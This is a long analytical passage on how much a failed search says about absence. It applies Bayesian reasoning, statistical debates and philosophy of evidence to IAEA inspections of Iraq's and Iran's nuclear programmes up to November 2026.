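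For a single hidden site, d is the share of possible sites that inspectors have searched, again assuming that they recognise what they see. *Missing data as data* similarly argues that hearing of no burglaries from 99 per cent of a city's residents is much better evidence that there were none than hearing the same from 10 per cent. But to reach a detection probability of 95 per cent in this way, inspectors would have had to visit 9,500 of the 10,000 sites.

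The IAEA chose sites that the old programme, satellite images or tips gave it reason to inspect, rather than choosing at random. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that a revived programme would use at least one of the 148 locations, because it needed the old staff, suitable buildings or heavy equipment, and a 90 per cent chance that inspectors would recognise it there. Then d is 0.72, and the observer who started at 50 per cent ends at 22 per cent, much lower than if inspectors had visited the same number of sites at random.

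The 80 per cent figure is the weak point of this argument. Iraq knew which sites the inspectors would expect it to use and could have avoided them, though it would have had to build from scratch somewhere else. A few random visits help against such a government because it cannot predict them, although each has little chance of finding anything.

The steps that every programme requires are harder for a government to avoid. To make its own bomb material, a state needs uranium, an enrichment plant or a reactor, specialised equipment and people who know how to use it. If inspectors have an even chance of noticing each of four such steps, and the chances are independent, they will miss all four one time in sixteen. They therefore have about a 94 per cent chance of noticing at least one, even if they have searched far less than 94 per cent of the country.

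Independence is a large assumption, though. A state that is good at hiding its purchases is probably good at hiding its scientists too. Suppose the state is equally likely to be bad at concealment, with a 90 per cent chance of being caught at each step, or good at it, with a 10 per cent chance. The average chance of detection at each step is still 50 per cent, but the chance of detecting at least one of the four steps falls to 67 per cent. A state that buys its bomb material abroad skips most of these steps.

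### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Doctors know the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" from a one-page note of that title in the *British Medical Journal* (Altman and Bland, 1995). The note is about clinical trials that fail to show that a treatment works. Researchers usually report a P value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. By convention, they call a result with a P value above 5 per cent "not significant". Altman and Bland warned that people often misinterpret such results, and thought this a far greater problem than the opposite case, in which a large trial finds a significant effect too small to matter to patients.

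A trial's detection probability is called its power. *Replication of null results* explains that a trial with 80 per cent power will miss a real effect of the assumed size 20 per cent of the time, and that trials with less power will miss it more often. A trial's power cannot be determined from its P value alone.

Under the usual convention, a useless treatment produces a significant result 5 per cent of the time, so f = 0.05 in the formula with false alarms. With 80 per cent power, a non-significant result multiplies the odds of a real effect by 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, and a reader who gave the effect a 50 per cent chance should lower that to 17 per cent. With 20 per cent power the multiplier is 0.84, and the same reader should go down only to 46 per cent. Altman and Bland's warning is therefore compatible with Bayes' rule. A non-significant result in a small trial is evidence of absence, but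 too weak to rely on. The same is true when an AI system fails a weak test of some dangerous capability.

In a later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), the two statisticians gave a real example. Researchers had concluded that removing the adenoids was not effective against further ear infections and could not be recommended. But their 95 per cent confidence interval was compatible with a fall of 18 percentage points in the risk, which many parents would think worthwhile. The researchers had designed the study to look for a 25 per cent reduction.

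Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends equivalence tests and confidence intervals to biologists who want to show that there is no meaningful effect, and likelihood ratios or Bayes factors to those who want to know whether there is any effect. In an equivalence test, the researcher decides how large an effect would matter and then tests whether the data rule out anything that large. Inspectors can do something similar by naming the smallest programme they would expect to detect. They could then make a strong claim that a state has no enrichment plant without having to rule out a few physicists working on a computer.

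### Sober, Strevens and the disputed number

The philosopher Elliott Sober would have inspectors leave prior beliefs out of their assessment of the evidence. As Strevens explains, Sober relies on the law of likelihood, under which evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Two governments with different prior beliefs can then at least agree on how strongly the search result supports one hypothesis over the other.

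Sober's main example is about fossils. If two species share an ancestor, creatures intermediate between them probably existed, so an intermediate fossil is evidence of common ancestry. It follows mathematically that failing to find one is evidence against common ancestry. But very few animals become fossils, and people find very few of those fossils, so the search would probably fail whether or not the species shared an ancestor. The failure is therefore very weak evidence. On Sober's reading, people who say "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" are exaggerating slightly, because they mean that it is hardly any evidence.

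Strevens finds this an odd account of what statisticians mean, since they would be proclaiming something they know to be false. He suggests that they mean "absence of evidence is not objective evidence of absence". By objective he means that investigators can agree on the probabilities. To work out how probable it was that an expedition would miss the fossil, they need to know how the animal lived, how it might have been fossilised and whether the fossil would have ended up where the expedition dug. Scientists may reasonably disagree about these questions and so arrive at different likelihood ratios.

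A successful search avoids this problem, at least when the question is whether the intermediate creature existed. A creature that never existed leaves no fossils, so a single fossil proves that it did exist, however unlikely anyone thought the find was. After an unsuccessful search, everyone agrees that the creature is less likely to have existed, but not on how much less likely. According to Strevens, they then have no way to decide whether it probably never existed or they have not looked nearly hard enough.

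The Security Council was in roughly this position in March 2003. The discovery of a working centrifuge plant would have convinced every member. When inspectors found none, members could agree that a programme was somewhat less likely but still disagree about d, the probability that the inspectors would have found one if it existed. If their estimates of d ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, a member who started at 50 per cent could end anywhere between 33 and 9 per cent. The three-hypothesis example has the same weakness. Its search has an average detection probability of 0.5 only because the analyst assumed that half the possible programmes were findable. Another analyst could assume that all of them were perfectly hidden, and would then learn nothing from the failed search.

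Strevens acknowledges that his reading of the slogan has an extreme consequence: no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence of absence unless it had covered every possible place. He says he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it, and that the doctrine may go a little too far. It does seem to go too far for Iraq. He also holds that objectivity comes in degrees, and inspectors can make d more objective by testing their methods on things they know are there. For example, when their river survey detected traces of Iraq's permitted medical isotopes, everyone had some reason to believe it would have detected certain other things too, and anyone who still thought the survey useless would have needed to explain why.

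### Brewer's objection

According to what Brewer calls the Probabilistic View, absence of evidence is strong evidence of absence only where people had good reason to expect to find something. Brewer attributes this view to Sober and to Efraim Wallach, who has applied it to archaeology. Human settlements leave many durable objects that stand out from their surroundings, so if archaeologists dig and find none, there was probably no settlement.

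Brewer thinks the Probabilistic View does not account for what geologists do. Plate tectonics is the process in which sections of the Earth's crust move and slide beneath one another, and geologists disagree by billions of years about when it began. Many think that certain rocks form only through this process, including blueschist, which needs unusual pressures and temperatures. With a few doubtful exceptions, these rocks date only from the Neoproterozoic era, which began about a billion years ago, or later. Robert Stern infers that modern plate tectonics did not begin before then. But fewer traces survive from older periods, so on the Probabilistic View the absence of older examples should hardly count as evidence.

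Brewer nevertheless thinks that geologists are right to treat the absence as evidence, because doing so leads to useful research. He calls this the Pragmatic View. Once Stern had drawn his conclusion, anyone who believed in an earlier start had to explain what had happened to the blueschist. Some have proposed that it eroded, others that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster, and others that the early Earth never formed it. Geologists can investigate each explanation, and if all of the explanations fail, the missing rocks become stronger evidence.

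This is good advice for conducting an inquiry, and it applies to Iraq. A government that rejected the IAEA's finding could have been asked where the programme was, how it got its uranium and why the inspectors had missed it. If a government will not explain how a programme could have escaped detection, it gives inspectors nothing to check.

It is less convincing as an objection to the Probabilistic View. Stern argues that the missing rocks would have survived, rather than just assuming that their absence is informative. He says that erosion should affect the three kinds of rock differently, yet their frequencies rise and fall together, and that other traces of plate tectonics survive from an even earlier period. Critics can reply that some catastrophe destroyed the evidence from the years in between, but both sides are then arguing about the detection probability, as Sober would expect. Brewer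 himself describes these arguments as consistent with the Probabilistic View.

The pragmatic argument also supports the opposite assumption. An intelligence service could assume that a hidden programme exists, and this would also suggest things to investigate. Provisional assumptions carry little risk in geology, where nobody is harmed if Stern turns out to be a billion years out. A government acting on one may stop looking for a programme if it assumes there is none, or invade if it assumes there is one.

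### Blair's defence of the intelligence agencies

After the war, many people took the failure to find weapons as proof that the intelligence agencies had reasoned badly. *Superforecasting*, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), calls this a bait and switch, in which people answer the easy question of whether the agencies' judgement was correct and believe they have answered the hard question of whether it was reasonable.

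Bruce Blair, a former nuclear missile launch officer who headed the Center for Defense Information in Washington, tried to answer this question with Bayes' rule. He imagined a leader who is 99.9 per cent sure that a dictator is amassing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The leader's intelligence service detects a secret programme 75 per cent of the time when one exists, and wrongly reports one 25 per cent of the time when none does. The service then conducts a comprehensive review and finds no reliable evidence of weapons.

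With these error rates, a clean review divides the odds by three. The leader starts at 999 to 1, so he should still be 99.7 per cent sure after one clean review, 99.1 per cent after two and 92.5 per cent after four in a row. His confidence should fall below 50 per cent only after the seventh. Blair concluded that it was logical for people to go on believing in Iraq's weapons for a long time, and that it usually takes 10 to 20 reviews for belief to settle on the truth.

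The arithmetic is right, but nearly everything depends on the 99.9 per cent. This is what happens with Blair's error rates and other starting points:

| Belief before any review | After one clean review | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 92.5% |
| 90% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

A leader who was 90 per cent sure at the start that the weapons existed should think them unlikely after the third review.

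Blair justified so high a figure by pointing to the weapons capabilities that UNSCOM had listed as unaccounted for in 1998, Iraq's failure to disclose them fully in December 2002, and a broad consensus that Iraq at least had stockpiles of chemical and biological agents. These reasons may support confidence about chemical and biological weapons, but they do not support near-certainty about a nuclear programme. The IAEA had no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues in 1998, and two American intelligence offices disputed the nuclear findings in the October 2002 estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) also noted a shift between earlier American assessments and that estimate, so the certainty of 2003 was not simply long-standing background knowledge.

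Blair called his error rates reasonable approximations but gave no data for them. He also used the same rates whether the clean report came from spies or from the head of a UN inspection team, although inspectors can enter buildings and take samples. If inspectors' reports were right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not there was anything to find, even his near-certain leader's confidence would fall to 73 per cent after two independent clean reports and 13 per cent after three.

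For the intelligence services, 75 per cent may be too high. Berkowitz (2004), in *Why We Didn't Get the Picture*, summed up the failure as collecting a little and assuming a lot. If a service has collected little, its failure to find weapons is only weak evidence that there are none, which helps Blair's argument. But its warnings also deserve little weight, and they were part of the reason for believing the weapons existed.

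A bias towards pessimism also changes the result. RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) suggested that analysts naturally stress the downside of a risk, and that policymakers had compounded this by stressing the risk that Saddam Hussein had such weapons. Suppose that pessimistic analysts raise the alarm in 95 per cent of guilty countries and 75 per cent of innocent ones. Each alarm multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.27, so about thirty independent alarms would be needed to raise the probability of guilt from 50 to 99.9 per cent. With Blair's error rates, it would take seven. A clean report from the same pessimistic analysts would divide the odds by five, because they so rarely give one.

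Blair's method also requires each review to be independent of the others. Reviewers who use the same satellite images and trust the same defectors will repeat each other's mistakes, and four reviews of one file may provide little more evidence than one. ElBaradei's four reports to the Council between 9 January and 7 March 2003 described a single search at four stages, so they were not independent either. It is sensible to use only the latest report and give it a higher detection probability than the first.

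Blair showed that it can be rational to keep believing in weapons that nobody can find, but not that it was rational in the case of Iraq's nuclear programme, because he never separated that programme from chemical and biological weapons or justified his numbers for it.

He was not defending the war, however. Warnings should also change beliefs slowly. A leader who initially thinks an attack has a one in a thousand chance should still put it below 10 per cent after four warnings in a row. Blair concluded that even good intelligence could not normally justify a preventive war. The economist Charles Wolf disagreed in RAND's *The Decision for War Was Still Right* (2003). He argued that failing to find weapons in Iraq would not discredit an estimate of five to one that it had them, and that President Bush had to decide whether overlooking real weapons would be worse than acting against imaginary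 ones. If overlooking them would be four times as bad, acting makes sense at any probability above 20 per cent. By that rule, the government whose estimate fell from 50 to 23 per cent would go to war over a programme that it thought probably did not exist.

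## How has the IAEA worded absence in other countries?

ElBaradei chose his words about Iraq for that crisis, but for nearly every other country the IAEA uses set phrases in its annual Safeguards Statement. The Statement sets out what the agency could conclude about each group of states for the previous calendar year. A state's group depends on what it lets inspectors see as well as what they find, so many states that nobody suspects still don't receive the strongest wording.

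### The two standing conclusions

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has to report all its nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors check the reports. If they find no indication that the state has diverted any of this material from peaceful use, the agency concludes that the state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This non-diversion conclusion covers only what the state has declared. A state can receive it while running a secret plant on unreported uranium, as Iraq did before 1991.

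The IAEA's "broader conclusion" is that all nuclear material in the state, including any undeclared material, remained in peaceful activities. To draw this conclusion, the agency must find no diversion of declared material and no indications of undeclared material and activities, as the IAEA (2025) put it in a report on Iran.

Inspectors can seldom look for undeclared work under a comprehensive agreement alone, because it mostly gives them access to places the state has declared. In response to what Iraq had hidden, the agency's board approved a model supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. A state that accepts it also has to report uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the buildings on its nuclear sites and the workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit such places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples.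 The agency calls these visits complementary access. They are meant to answer questions and check that declarations are complete, and do not give inspectors a right to search the country systematically.

In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, 137 of which also had an Additional Protocol in force. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, including Morocco for the first time. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a response to the agency's safeguards report for 2025, again gives 75. The agency was still evaluating 63 other states that had accepted both instruments. It had therefore not yet drawn its strongest conclusion for nearly half the states that had given it its full set of legal powers.

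The IAEA cannot draw a conclusion for some states because they have an old version of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. According to the IAEA, the old version suspends both the state's duty to send an initial report on its material and the agency's right to carry out verification there. The EU has urged these states to update or cancel their protocols, but hardly anyone takes the missing conclusion as a sign that they are building bombs.

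### How an evaluation reaches the broader conclusion

Agency analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results, environmental samples, satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments. They also work out how the state could obtain bomb material, given its industry, and look for signs of activity along each route. If something is inconsistent, the agency asks for an explanation or sends inspectors. It draws the broader conclusion once no open question points to undeclared work.

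Reaching this conclusion can take many years. South Africa, which had opened its uranium accounts to inspectors in 1991, did not receive it until 2010. The agency also has to renew the conclusion every year, because a finding about 2024 does not cover what a government did in 2025.

The broader conclusion is a positive statement about a whole country, but it rests on two failures to find anything. Only a high probability of detection justifies that inference, and the Safeguards Statement gives no figure for it. Undeclared uranium was found in Mosul two years after Iraq had received the conclusion, which shows that small amounts can go undetected even in a full evaluation.

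### Iran in November 2003

Iran has had a comprehensive agreement since 1974 but has never received the broader conclusion. In 2003, after an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, inspectors established that Iran had been hiding centrifuge work for 18 years. It had also enriched a little uranium with lasers and separated a small amount of plutonium.

ElBaradei reported on 10 November 2003 that "to date" there was "no evidence" that Iran's previously undeclared material and activities were related to a nuclear weapons programme. He added that, because of Iran's past concealment, the agency would need time before it could conclude that the programme was exclusively peaceful. His inspectors had visited the sites Iran had agreed to open, taken samples and studied the new account of its programme that Iran had submitted in October. They did not yet have the powers of the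 Additional Protocol, which Iran signed on 18 December and began to apply provisionally that month.

John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called the finding "simply impossible to believe". He argued that such a large covert effort made sense only as part of a weapons programme.

Bolton was right about the meaning of the word "evidence". A state that wants a bomb is more likely to enrich uranium in secret than a state that wants reactor fuel, so the secrecy was evidence of a weapons programme. ElBaradei seems to have meant something closer to proof, such as a document or component that tied the hidden work to a weapon, and "no proof to date" would have been easier to defend.

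The agency later agreed with much of Bolton's conclusion too. In 2015 it assessed that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. ElBaradei had therefore reported "no evidence" of a link to weapons in a country that had been working on them. Eight months earlier, he had used almost the same wording to report no evidence of a revived programme in Iraq, which had none. Inspectors in Iraq could enter any building without notice, while in Iran they depended on what the government chose to show them.

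### The cut-off dates of 2015

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006. That month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors reported Iran to the Security Council after more than three years of investigation. The Council then adopted six resolutions against Iran. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief, and the agency committed to finishing its inquiry into past weapons work by the end of the year.

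The IAEA published its final assessment of Iran's past nuclear work on 2 December 2015. It judged that Iran had made a coordinated effort on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device up to the end of 2003. It also judged that some activities continued after 2003, but that none of the work went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain relevant skills. The agency had "no credible indications" of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with such work.

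The word "credible" limits the finding much as "plausible" did in ElBaradei's report on Iraq. Unlike an inspector who reports no indication of a programme, one who reports no credible indication may have a lead but disbelieve it or think it too weak.

The agency based its assessment on documents, intelligence from member states, interviews and a visit to Parchin, a military site where it suspected Iran had tested explosives. Iranian staff collected samples at the suspected building while the agency monitored the work. Iran had altered the site extensively since February 2012, and the agency reported that this had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

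In its assessment, the agency found that weapons work had taken place in Iran and named the year after which it had no credible sign of more. It did not say that the programme was peaceful, although Iranian officials presented the assessment as confirmation that it was. The Board closed the inquiry on 15 December.

Governments had also given the broader conclusion a legal role in the 2015 settlement, though the agency never reached that conclusion for Iran. The Security Council had asked the director general to report as soon as the agency did so, according to the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

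In the years that followed, the agency used both of its standing conclusions in its regular reports on Iran. Crisis Group quotes Rafael Grossi, director general since 2019, telling the Board in September 2020 that the agency "continues to verify the non-diversion" of the material Iran had declared, while evaluations of the absence of undeclared material "continue". The agency could confirm that declared material had not been diverted, but not that Iran had no undeclared material.

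In 2019 and 2020, while Iran was again applying the Additional Protocol, inspectors used it to visit three undeclared places, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. They found man-made uranium particles at each. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, before it had explained the particles.

### May and June 2025

In November 2024 the Board adopted a resolution, printed in The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024), that pressed Iran to cooperate on these questions. It also asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of whether Iran had or had used undeclared nuclear material. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

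Grossi told the Board on 9 June that the agency had concluded the three places, and possibly others, were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that Iran had carried out until the early 2000s (IAEA, 2025). He said Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible, and had tried to sanitise the sites.

The assessment of the present was much milder. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* highlights the agency's statement that it had "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured programme of the same type. The statement applied only to a programme like the old one, with an organised set of secret sites. It did not cover a few scientists working on designs, or a government stockpiling enriched uranium in declared plants so that it could build a bomb quickly if it chose.

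Grossi also told the Board that the agency would "not be in a position to provide assurance" that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped to resolve the open questions (UN News, 2025). This is compatible with the agency having no credible indication of a current weapons programme. To give that assurance, the agency would have needed to know what had happened to the material and equipment from the old sites, and only Iran could tell it.

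In June 2025, the IAEA mostly lacked explanations from Iran. Inspectors were still in Iran's declared plants almost every day. But Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so they had no right of complementary access at other sites, and they had lost access to the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges. They knew a great deal about the enriched uranium but rather little about how many centrifuges Iran could have installed elsewhere.

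Each side could cite the assessment in support of its view. In an explanatory note, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran treated the absence of any evidence of diversion as confirmation that its programme was peaceful. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, argued that there was no cause for concern as long as the agency was monitoring Iran's activities. A former member of the agency's safeguards staff, who writes the blog Soldier of the Pen (2025), replied that concern ends only when the agency has drawn the broader conclusion. He overstated the case, since more than a hundred states lack that conclusion and few of them worry anyone. But he was right that monitoring declared plants cannot show what a state does elsewhere.

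On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed to cooperate over the undeclared material and sites. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. The phrase comes from Article 19 of Iran's agreement, which allows the Board to report a state to the Security Council on that basis, even if the agency has not shown that the state diverted anything. Governments that accept such an agreement accept the burden of proof to that extent.

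Israel attacked Iran the next day. During the strikes, Grossi told CNN that the agency had had no proof of a systematic effort to move towards a nuclear weapon. A spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry complained that this came too late. Grossi had reported much the same on 31 May, but alongside findings that governments hostile to Iran had more reason to quote.

### The loss of access

The Israeli strikes, which the United States joined on 22 June, lasted until 24 June. Inspectors stopped work for safety reasons when the strikes began, and Iran agreed to this, according to a September report (IAEA, 2025). By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran. Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. In September it agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but in November it declared that agreement terminated.

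The agency's last figures for Iran's enriched uranium, published in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026), are for 13 June 2025. The agency estimated the whole stock at 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, so the estimate relied on Iran's information and the plants' operating records for only about 8 kilograms. At 60 per cent, 440.9 kilograms contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the agency counts as enough for one bomb. The uranium would need further enrichment to reach weapon grade, about 90 per cent.

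These figures were very precise for that one day, but they have become less useful ever since. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. It told Iran at the end of July 2025 that verification was already overdue (IAEA, 2026). In November 2025 the agency warned that the longer it went without verification, the greater the risk that it would be unable to give assurance (IAEA, 2025).

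The IAEA's wording grew firmer over time. In January 2026 it wrote to Iran that, without reports and access, it "would not be able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared material. Iran replied that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspectors stopped their remaining work.

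By June 2026 Iran had 22 declared nuclear facilities. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station on 1–3 June, and the agency thanked Iran for its help there. They had no access to any other facility during the period covered by the agency's June report, although the June 2025 strikes had not damaged ten facilities outside Bushehr. The agency said it "cannot verify" whether Iran had suspended enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work, or how much uranium and how many centrifuges it had.

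The agency also did not know where one of the plants was. Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in June 2025. Inspectors were due to see it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Iran later told the agency that the plant had been attacked but did not say whether it had contained nuclear material. Part of the problem is a dispute over when a state must report a new plant. The agency holds that Iran must provide design information as soon as it decides to build, but Iran stopped following this rule in 2021. The older rule lets a state wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

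### The position in November 2026

In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency had warned of this in January and now reported it as a finding. It was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, and still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. It had visited Bushehr again in September. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium were also unknown.

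Satellite images are a partial substitute for inspectors. Early in 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, but they did not show what the vehicles carried. In October, Grossi said there were no indications that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed plants (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Building work is hard to hide from above, so the lack of such signs is useful evidence about those plants, but not about any plant whose location the agency does not know.

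In June, Grossi had also mentioned a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched uranium was still near the Isfahan plant. The agency has said it believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. It can base such a belief on satellite images and what it knew before the war, but inspectors would have to measure the uranium before the agency could report a finding.

In September the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. This was the first such referral in 20 years, according to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. It was based on a non-compliance finding that predated the war and concerned the uranium particles, but much of the debate was about the bombed sites. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) spoke for France, Germany, the United Kingdom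 and the United States. She correctly quoted the agency as unable to verify that there had been no diversion, and attributed this to "Iran's refusal to engage". She mentioned the attacks only as "safety concerns" that had affected verification, and added that the agency saw no current technical or safety reason inspectors could not return.

Russia, China and Iran rejected the legality of the vote. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that Iran pointed out that Israel had attacked within hours of the Board's resolution in June 2025. The 2026 war began a day after the agency reported renewed activity near bombed sites. Governments plan such campaigns well in advance, so the agency's words can hardly have caused them. But Iran has some reason to fear that others will use a report that inspectors lack access to justify an attack.

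The same arguments came up again at the Board on 19 November. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Neither side could use the agency's report to show where the uranium was.

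### What "not able to conclude" leaves open

The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian text of the November report, gave one of the most accurate readings of it. Tabnak wrote that the report does not in itself prove that Iran diverted material towards weapons, and that it stresses only that the agency cannot verify or give assurance that Iran did not.

The formula from the last section gives the same result. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Iran has moved some of its enriched uranium to a secret workshop. Inspectors who have not been let in have no chance of discovering this, so d = 0 and the estimate stays at 20 per cent. "No indication" after a thorough search should lower the observer's estimate, but "not in a position to provide assurance" should leave it unchanged if the only reason for that wording is that nobody could look.

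A refusal of access may be evidence that a state is hiding something, but how strong that evidence is depends on why the state would refuse. If states with something to hide refuse nine times in ten and innocent states once in ten, a refusal multiplies the odds by nine and raises the observer's estimate of the probability that the state is hiding something from 20 to 69 per cent. An innocent state that has been attacked twice might well refuse too, especially if inspectors wanted the location of a plant that bombers had not found. If it would refuse three times in four, the multiplier falls to 1.2 and the estimate rises only to 23 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the dispute between Farrey and Najafi is largely about which pair of refusal rates is closer to the truth. Fear of attack is a better explanation for keeping the Isfahan plant's location secret than for closing undamaged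 research reactors whose locations are well known.

The agency uses similar wording for gaps with different causes, and Iran has several such gaps. Since 2021 the agency has been unable to give credible assurance about undeclared material because Iran does not apply the Additional Protocol. In June 2025 it could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful because Iran had not explained the uranium particles. Since the strikes it has also been unable to account for uranium that its inspectors had previously weighed. Agreeing to apply the protocol would help with the first gap, but Iran would also have to explain credibly where the particles came from, and the uranium would have to be measured again. If bombing scattered or buried some of it, the new total may fall short by an amount that neither Iran nor the agency can ever fully explain.

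Ukraine has also lost the broader conclusion. In its June 2026 statement, the EU regretted that the agency was again unable to draw it, because conditions outside Ukraine's control keep inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. The agency still drew a safeguards conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 and found no indications that would raise a proliferation concern. It could not draw any conclusion about the material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

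## How should inspectors state their confidence that something is absent?

The IAEA set out the limits of its findings more than five years before the Iraq war. On 6 October 1997 its director general, Hans Blix, sent the Security Council a summary of six years' work in Iraq, which the UN circulated two days later as *Note by the Secretary-General* (1997). The agency had found no significant discrepancy between Iraq's declaration and its own picture of the old programme. But the IAEA (1997) gave no absolute assurance that the declaration was complete, because there was a remote possibility that duplicate plants, or some activity outside that picture, had gone undetected. In the English text quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the agency called "some uncertainty" inevitable in any country-wide effort to prove the absence of things that are easy to conceal, and said that how much uncertainty is acceptable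 "is a policy judgement".

### Who decides how much is enough?

The leader of the agency's Iraq team repeated the point when he briefed the Council on 24 November. *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1997) includes the team leader's notes, which describe the judgement as "not a technical one". The agency's role was to submit factual reports, and the Council had to determine whether the facts "might be interpreted favourably".

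This division of labour makes sense because inspectors know what their instruments can detect, but have no special knowledge of how much risk a country should run to avoid a war. Governments also decide how thorough the search should be. An article in the IAEA's bulletin pointed out that a more thorough search gives more assurance but costs more, is more intrusive and may raise more false alarms.

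One item in the 1997 report shows how the division can work. Uranium concentrate containing 98,512 kilograms of uranium went into the plant at Al Jesira, and 86,607 kilograms came out as uranium dioxide. The agency estimated that waste and damaged equipment held another 10,140 kilograms. That left 1,765 kilograms unexplained, on what the agency called a cautious estimate. The missing uranium contained about 12.5 kilograms of uranium-235, half the amount the agency counts as enough for one bomb, and Iraq would have needed a working enrichment plant to extract it. A government could use these figures to decide whether the gap was acceptable.

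Inspectors cannot avoid judgement altogether, though. ElBaradei had to decide which indications were "plausible", and by promising "credible assurance" he implied that he would also decide when the assurance was good enough. Governments often want a verdict too. The UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003) records that on 7 March Blix noted people were asking whether Iraq had cooperated "immediately, unconditionally, and actively". He said that his factual descriptions contained the answers, but he also offered a more direct one. He said Iraq's recent initiatives could be seen as active or even proactive, but after three to four months they did not amount to immediate cooperation. Because he had also given the factual descriptions, a member who disagreed with his judgement could still argue from them.

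### "No evidence" and "no indication"

The simplest report is "no evidence", which inspectors can give without claiming more than they know. But it can be equally true whether they searched thoroughly or not at all. In 2003 ElBaradei used nearly the same words about Iraq and Iran, although inspectors had very different access in the two countries.

Chen Zak, writing for the Washington Institute before Iran accepted wider inspections, described how a government can exploit a statement that inspectors found nothing. Iran invited the IAEA in 1991 to visit any location in the country, and inspectors made four visits. The two sides agreed beforehand on the sites, timing and equipment. To avoid an atmosphere of mistrust, the inspectors did not use satellite navigation, so they could not be sure that their hosts had taken them to the sites they had asked to see. Zak wrote that Iran obtained statements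 of "no findings" from these visits and presented them as clean bills of health. She urged the IAEA to explain carefully what such a statement means.

Stating a finding's scope and date removes some of this ambiguity. For example, *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (IAEA, 1998) limited one clean result to "the facilities inspected" during ten days in late 1997, so readers can see that it does not cover other buildings or later months.

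People drop such qualifiers when they repeat a finding. The United Nations left "to date" out of its summary of ElBaradei's main finding of 7 March 2003, although PBS (2003) kept it. In the 1990s, some news stories went further and reported that the agency was about to give Iraq a clean bill of health. ElBaradei wrote in an article for the IAEA that nothing "could be further from the truth". Even with the scope and date, a reader knows only where and when inspectors looked, not how likely they were to notice a programme.

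### Words for probabilities

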